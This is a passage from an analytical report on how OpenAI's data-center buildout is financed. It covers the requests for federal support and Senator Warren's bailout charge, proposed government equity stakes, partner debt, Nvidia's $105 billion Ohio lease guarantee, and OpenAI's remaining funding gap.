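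In a separate paragraph, Lehane proposed "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers. His examples were copper, aluminum, electrical steel, rare earths, semiconductor inputs and grid equipment such as transformers, where he saw Chinese competition or long delays. The money could come at first from existing programs under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries important to national defense, and from the Energy Department's loan office. He also wanted federal loans and grants for transmission lines and a national reserve of raw materials.

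In the letter, OpenAI does not ask for a loan guarantee for its data centers. It does propose a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. OpenAI could presumably hope to win some of that business.

| Kind of support | Who would benefit directly | Did OpenAI ask for it in October 2025? | Altman's position in November 2025 |
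|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Companies building chip-supply plants, grid equipment, AI servers or AI data centers | Yes | In favor |
| Grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers | Makers of grid equipment, metals and chip inputs | Yes | In favor of industry-wide support; had discussed guarantees for chip factories |
| Data centers for government use | Government agencies and their private partners | Yes, for classified work | In favor, if the government gets the upside |
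| Loan guarantees for OpenAI's data centers | OpenAI, its partners and their lenders | No | Against |

Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, soon contrasted the letter with Altman's post. Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole sector, not OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). On Friday he added that the tax credit was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", but said reindustrialization would help everyone in the industry, "including us" (DZRH's *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit*).

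He was right that the tax credit and the guarantee are different, but the credit could easily be worth more. Senator Elizabeth Warren puts the credit at 35 percent. If Congress let it cover the whole $50 billion purchase in the earlier example, the government would give up $17.5 billion in tax. The guarantee would save the company at most $7 billion in interest over five years. A tax credit costs the government money even if the project succeeds, while a guarantee costs it little unless the borrower defaults, when the loss can be very large. Where OpenAI rents, the credit would probably go to the owner, such as Oracle, and OpenAI would benefit only if the owner passed some of it on through lower rent.

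In an earlier paper that is more awkward for OpenAI, the company urged the same White House office to support builders of AI infrastructure with tax credits, loans and similar tools. The paper dates from March 2025, eight months before Altman's post. Warren (2026) quotes this request and reads it as covering federal lending to companies like OpenAI.

### Warren's charge

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, on 18 November 2025. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), raised the possibility that OpenAI had "a deliberate strategy" of tying itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that the government would have to rescue it. She asked whether officials had met AI companies about a backstop, and wanted answers by 1 December.

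Sacks had not replied by 28 January 2026, when Warren wrote to Altman. She accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its possible failures. She argued that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI in his post but had not rejected them for the whole AI industry, and that OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide support. She asked, among other things, whether OpenAI stood by its October letter, what it had discussed with the government, and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She set a deadline of 13 February. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

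Some of Warren's wording goes further than the documents. Her November letter says OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act for grants or guarantees that could support its own commercial data centers, but Lehane suggested using it for manufacturers and materials. In announcing the January letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) referred to "overt requests" for federal support to backstop OpenAI's financial commitments, but the letter itself refers, more accurately, to requests for support for the AI industry.

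The best case for OpenAI is that it made its main requests openly, before the controversy, and for industries with real shortages. A transformer factory funded by a federal loan would also help homes and ordinary businesses. Warren herself calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever applied for a guarantee on its data centers.

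The best argument for Warren's position is that OpenAI, as a buyer planning 30 GW of capacity, would be among the largest beneficiaries of cheaper transformers, servers and data centers, whoever received the government's money. The Decoder likewise argued that industry-wide loans or guarantees would move risk onto the public while a dominant company like OpenAI gained the most. OpenAI's finance chief had also just told an audience that she had a federal guarantee in mind.

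OpenAI's denial therefore looks accurate about formal requests for its data centers, but much less convincing about what the company wanted, because it had asked for public money that would make its buildout cheaper. Whether that counts as a bailout depends partly on the definition, since a bailout normally comes after a company gets into trouble.

Public credit can also reach the industry indirectly. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, lists ways the government has already helped. For example, the public took on risk when the government backed a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply power for Microsoft's data centers.

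### A government stake in OpenAI

In 2026 the discussion moved from government support for AI companies to ways the government or the public might share in the gains from AI. In April OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every American a share in the growth from AI. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

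The companies would donate a small share of their stock, which industry sources expected to be 1 to 5 percent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders instead wanted a one-time 50 percent tax on top AI companies, paid in stock, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Sacks had recently left the White House.

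Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting the stock in Trump Accounts, a federal program of investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund (Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*).

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to CNN's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). Altman and other executives wanted the leading American AI companies to put similar stakes into a fund modeled on the one that invests Alaska's oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake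 days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

A donated stake differs from a guarantee because a guarantor promises to pay a company's lenders if it defaults, while a shareholder owes them nothing. When a company fails, shareholders are paid last, after lenders and suppliers. If OpenAI collapsed, the government's shares could become worthless, but taxpayers would have paid nothing for them. OpenAI would receive no cash for the shares, and its other shareholders would bear the cost of the gift.

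The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues that a government with shares in AI companies would have a direct incentive to rescue them with public money if they got into trouble. Lenders might expect this and charge OpenAI lower interest, giving it part of the benefit of a government guarantee without a formal one.

A 5 percent stake would give the government a fairly weak financial incentive to rescue OpenAI, because it would keep only five cents of every dollar of share value the rescue saved. If the fund also held stock in OpenAI's rivals, it might recover some of its OpenAI losses as those companies took over OpenAI's customers. The political incentive could be stronger, especially under Bessent's plan, because millions of families would see the loss in their children's accounts.

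A government stake in OpenAI would also create a conflict of interest, even if the company never needed rescuing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that in the summer of 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Days before the stake became public, the White House had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the releases it was supposed to judge. A company waiting for approval also has an obvious reason to offer the government something, even if Altman sincerely wants the public to share in the gains.

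The July talks were at a very early stage. By early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced an agreement.

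## Who is paying for the build, and does the financing add up?

Without a federal guarantee, OpenAI has to finance its data centers privately. Its revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 covers a little less than half of its cash spending of roughly $80 billion, and investors cover most of the rest. But much of the construction cost never appears in OpenAI's accounts, because cloud companies, landlords and their lenders pay for it first and collect rent later.

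### Shareholders

By October 2025, OpenAI had raised about $47 billion in venture capital, according to The Decoder. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion more, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Tech Times reports that other investors had brought the round to $122 billion when it closed on 31 March, at a valuation of $852 billion.

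The next round went less well. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that investors wired $11 billion on 6 November. In early December OpenAI was still looking for the other $9 billion and had given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders.

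The missing $9 billion would cover only about ten weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate. The reluctance matters more as a sign of what investors will pay in OpenAI's much larger share sale, the stock market listing planned for 2027. Faisal puts the listing in the first half of the year. Anthropic's listing in November showed that the market can supply very large sums, with a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. But the listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that investors had first expected.

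OpenAI never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, so anyone who buys at the listing will share the loss if the company fails.

### Partner debt

In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of debt connected with OpenAI's suppliers. *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) divides this into $30 billion borrowed by SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, $28 billion of loans to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the developer Crusoe, and $38 billion that Oracle and the developer Vantage were still discussing with banks. Partners had therefore borrowed $58 billion by then. The count omits everything borrowed in the year since.

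Investors considered some of these borrowers riskier than others. A credit default swap works like insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. In late 2025, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt this way for five years cost about $104,000 a year, up from $44,000 in September. The same coverage for CoreWeave's debt cost about $640,000 a year. CoreWeave expected about $5 billion of revenue that year and had $14 billion of debt, plus $39.1 billion of future data center leases.

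Oracle shows how the risk builds up for a partner that pays for construction up front. A gigawatt has a rule-of-thumb cost of $50 billion and would bring in about $67 billion in rent over five years, or roughly $13 billion a year. After two years Oracle would have collected $27 billion, which is $23 billion less than it spent, even before paying for power, staff and interest. If OpenAI stopped paying then, Oracle would need a new tenant for two-year-old machines.

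Oracle would owe its bondholders whatever OpenAI did, so its shareholders would take the first loss. Its lenders would suffer only if the damage threatened Oracle as a whole. Lenders to a developer with a single site are usually more exposed, because they often have little to rely on except the rent from that site.

Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, after selling $20 billion of debt and shares earlier that month. The funding also includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend Oracle money or let it pay later, according to the statement reproduced by Dina (2026) in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. Oracle expects its free cash flow to be positive in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in May 2028, and to exceed $30 billion the following year.

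If the statement is right, Oracle can build what it promised, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI can pay. The contract averages $60 billion a year, so Oracle probably couldn't reach its $30 billion target without OpenAI's rent. Oracle also published no breakdown of the funding, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is debt that Oracle will have to refinance or repay from that rent.

### Suppliers as investors

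According to OpenAI, Nvidia originally planned to invest up to $100 billion progressively as OpenAI deployed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, or a fifth of the usual estimate of the full cost. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion, which is not tied to deployment. Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public. He said the $30 billion was likely Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI before the listing.

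AMD gave OpenAI warrants instead of cash. These are rights to buy AMD shares at a cent each. If OpenAI earned all of them, it could own up to 10 percent of AMD and sell the shares to help pay for the chips. If AMD's shares traded at $200, all 160 million would be worth $32 billion. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company. They seem to have approved of the deal, since AMD's shares rose nearly 24 percent on the day it was announced. If OpenAI ran out of money and stopped buying chips, AMD would lose orders, but OpenAI would not earn the remaining warrants.

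Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion round that closed in March 2026, so 90 percent of the money came from companies that also stand to earn money from OpenAI's spending. Amazon was the largest investor. Its $50 billion equals 36 percent of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud over a period of years. SoftBank owns SB Energy, which is developing a campus for OpenAI in Ohio.

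### The Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest promise to support OpenAI is for this site in Pike County, Ohio, which includes a decommissioned uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build and own the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). The plan is for 8 GW of computing equipment and at least 10 GW of new power generation, which is probably why early reports described a 10 GW campus. The first 800 MW are due in 2028.

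OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly unlikely to default. Lenders are therefore wary of a project that depends on OpenAI paying rent for 20 years. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for the lease and construction debt (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Separate talks covered up to $350 billion of financing for chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day.

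By 14 August Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion and limited it to half the site, to address investors' concerns about Nvidia's risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Three days later it signed a deal to guarantee up to $105 billion, covering 4.25 GW, with an option to support the rest.

News reports described this promise in incompatible ways. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) has Nvidia agreeing "to spend" as much as $105 billion, which is wrong, because Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI defaults. (It is separately investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.) State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) emphasizes the rent, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, emphasizes the property. Both have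 a point, since a failure to pay rent triggers the guarantee but the value of the property determines how much Nvidia owes:

1. OpenAI misses payments under a lease, or becomes insolvent and defaults.
2. SB Energy tries to rent the site to someone else at the same price. If it can't, it tries to sell.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between a minimum value agreed in advance and whatever SB Energy recovers.
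4. OpenAI owes Nvidia the full amount that Nvidia paid.

Suppose the agreed minimum for one data center is $10 billion. If a new lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If nobody rents the building and it sells for $4 billion, Nvidia pays $6 billion. Nvidia's August announcement to the securities regulator did not include the actual minimum values, so the $105 billion cap gives the worst case but not the likely loss.

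The guarantee covers only "defined portions of lease and power payments", according to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026). It generally takes effect for each of nine phases when the lease for that phase begins. It shrinks as OpenAI pays, and ends after 20 years or when OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI failed while a phase was still under construction, SB Energy and its lenders would probably bear the loss on that phase.

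OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth little, as State of AI argues, because it would come due just after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. It could still have some value if OpenAI missed payments but survived, or if Nvidia recovered part of the money in a bankruptcy.

Nvidia could afford to pay in current conditions. Its two business segments earned $66.6 billion of operating income in the quarter ending July 2026, so $105 billion is less than five months of profit at that rate. But State of AI points out that OpenAI's insolvency would probably coincide with weak demand for data centers, which would make a replacement tenant hard to find. Nvidia's sales would probably be falling too. It had also promised $279 billion to its suppliers for parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, although it can cancel or change some of those agreements before it places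 firm orders.

Even with the guarantee, the project still has to raise the money. People familiar with it told Reuters that the amount of equity was undecided and might include SoftBank's own money and the proceeds of listing SB Energy. Project loans and possibly bonds would follow, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The chips are a separate, larger cost. Nvidia estimates in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that each generation of its systems at the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion. A week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, and some of that money might pay for these chips.

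The deal resembles what Sarah Friar had described nine months earlier, a guarantee that allows the financing to happen. But Nvidia's shareholders would bear any loss instead of taxpayers.

### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics fear that this makes demand look stronger than it is. Michael Burry, an investor who has bet against Nvidia's shares, said of the proposed Ohio guarantee, "around and around we go".

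In its account of the Ohio deal, Nvidia answers the charge with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but it doesn't address the objection that the project needs Nvidia's credit because lenders don't trust OpenAI's.

Nvidia hopes to sell about $600 billion of equipment for OpenAI's use through 2030, and its $30 billion investment equals 5 percent of those sales. Customers, lenders or other investors have to supply the other 95 percent, which suggests that Nvidia is not simply buying its own chips through OpenAI. The accusation of circular financing fits Amazon better, since its investment is more than a third of the business it expects in return. The Ohio guarantee is not circular in the narrow sense, because it gives OpenAI no money.

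The bigger danger is that the same companies would lose in several ways at once. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose its $30 billion stake, a large customer, some of its investment in SB Energy and up to $105 billion on the guarantee. Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Reuters that some circularity was inevitable because the industry has so few large companies. Hewson thought it mattered more whether the investments would earn decent returns.

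### What outside analysts found

According to Edwards, the bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207 billion to stay in business, even if its annual revenue passed $200 billion by 2030. OpenAI was projecting about $200 billion for 2030 at the time, so the gap came mainly from the size of its bills rather than from a low sales forecast.

OpenAI has since raised up to $133 billion. Subtracting that from HSBC's figure leaves $74 billion, provided HSBC had not already counted any of the money. This is a rough update, because OpenAI's revenue and spending projections have changed a great deal.

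Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments." That was a fair description of a company with about $12 billion of annual revenue, but it was less convincing as a forecast because most of the payments were years away, some were optional, and investors were willing to provide much more money.

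Favorable outside analyses tend to defend particular deals rather than the whole plan. State of AI, despite its criticism, calls the Ohio guarantee an excellent trade for Nvidia if demand for computing keeps growing and OpenAI survives, but OpenAI's survival is in doubt. The most complete case that the whole plan can work is still OpenAI's own July 2026 presentation, which assumes $350 billion of revenue in 2030.

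### How much OpenAI still has to raise

OpenAI is projected to burn $278 billion in cash through 2030, made up of the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026 and $233 billion after that. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, OpenAI has to find about $103 billion more by the end of 2030. At the average projected burn of $58 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, the $130 billion would last until early 2029.

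The calculation is rough:

- The $130 billion comes from one anonymous source, who may have been counting assets that OpenAI cannot easily spend. For all of it to be cash, OpenAI would need to have started 2026 with nearly $40 billion and received almost everything investors promised during the year, unless it also borrowed.
- The 2026 burn is higher than OpenAI expected. If the July presentation assumed $35 billion for the year, for example, the burn left for later years would be $243 billion, and the gap would grow by $10 billion.
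- OpenAI would end 2030 with no cash at all. Keeping a reserve of $30 billion would raise the gap to $133 billion.
- Free cash flow leaves out repayments of borrowed money, so any loans that fall due before 2031 would add to the total.

The outcome depends much more on revenue. The scenarios below all start from $36 billion in 2026. The 77 percent path shows the steady growth OpenAI would need to reach its 2030 projection.

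| Growth and spending, 2027–2030 | Change in the gap | Left to raise |
|---|---|---|
| 77% a year, spending as planned | None | $103bn |
| 65% a year, spending as planned | +$138bn | $241bn |
| 50% a year, spending as planned | +$285bn | $388bn |
| 50% a year, costs fall with sales | +$114bn | $217bn |
| 77% a year, a tenth of compute spending delayed past 2030 | −$86bn | $17bn |

The fourth row assumes that OpenAI saves 60 cents for every dollar of revenue it fails to earn, in line with its recent gross margin of about 40 percent. It would save that much only if it could give up the capacity it no longer needed. The last row generously assumes that OpenAI loses no sales from the delay and that the delayed spending would have come from its own cash rather than a partner's.

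Raising $103 billion looks possible. It is about 8 percent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation and less than the company raised in the round that closed in March 2026. Raising $388 billion would be far harder, because a company growing more slowly would probably be worth less. At half the current valuation, OpenAI would have to sell shares worth more than 60 percent of the company. It would probably cancel or delay capacity long before selling that much. That would save OpenAI cash, but a partner that had already borrowed to build the capacity would still owe its lenders.
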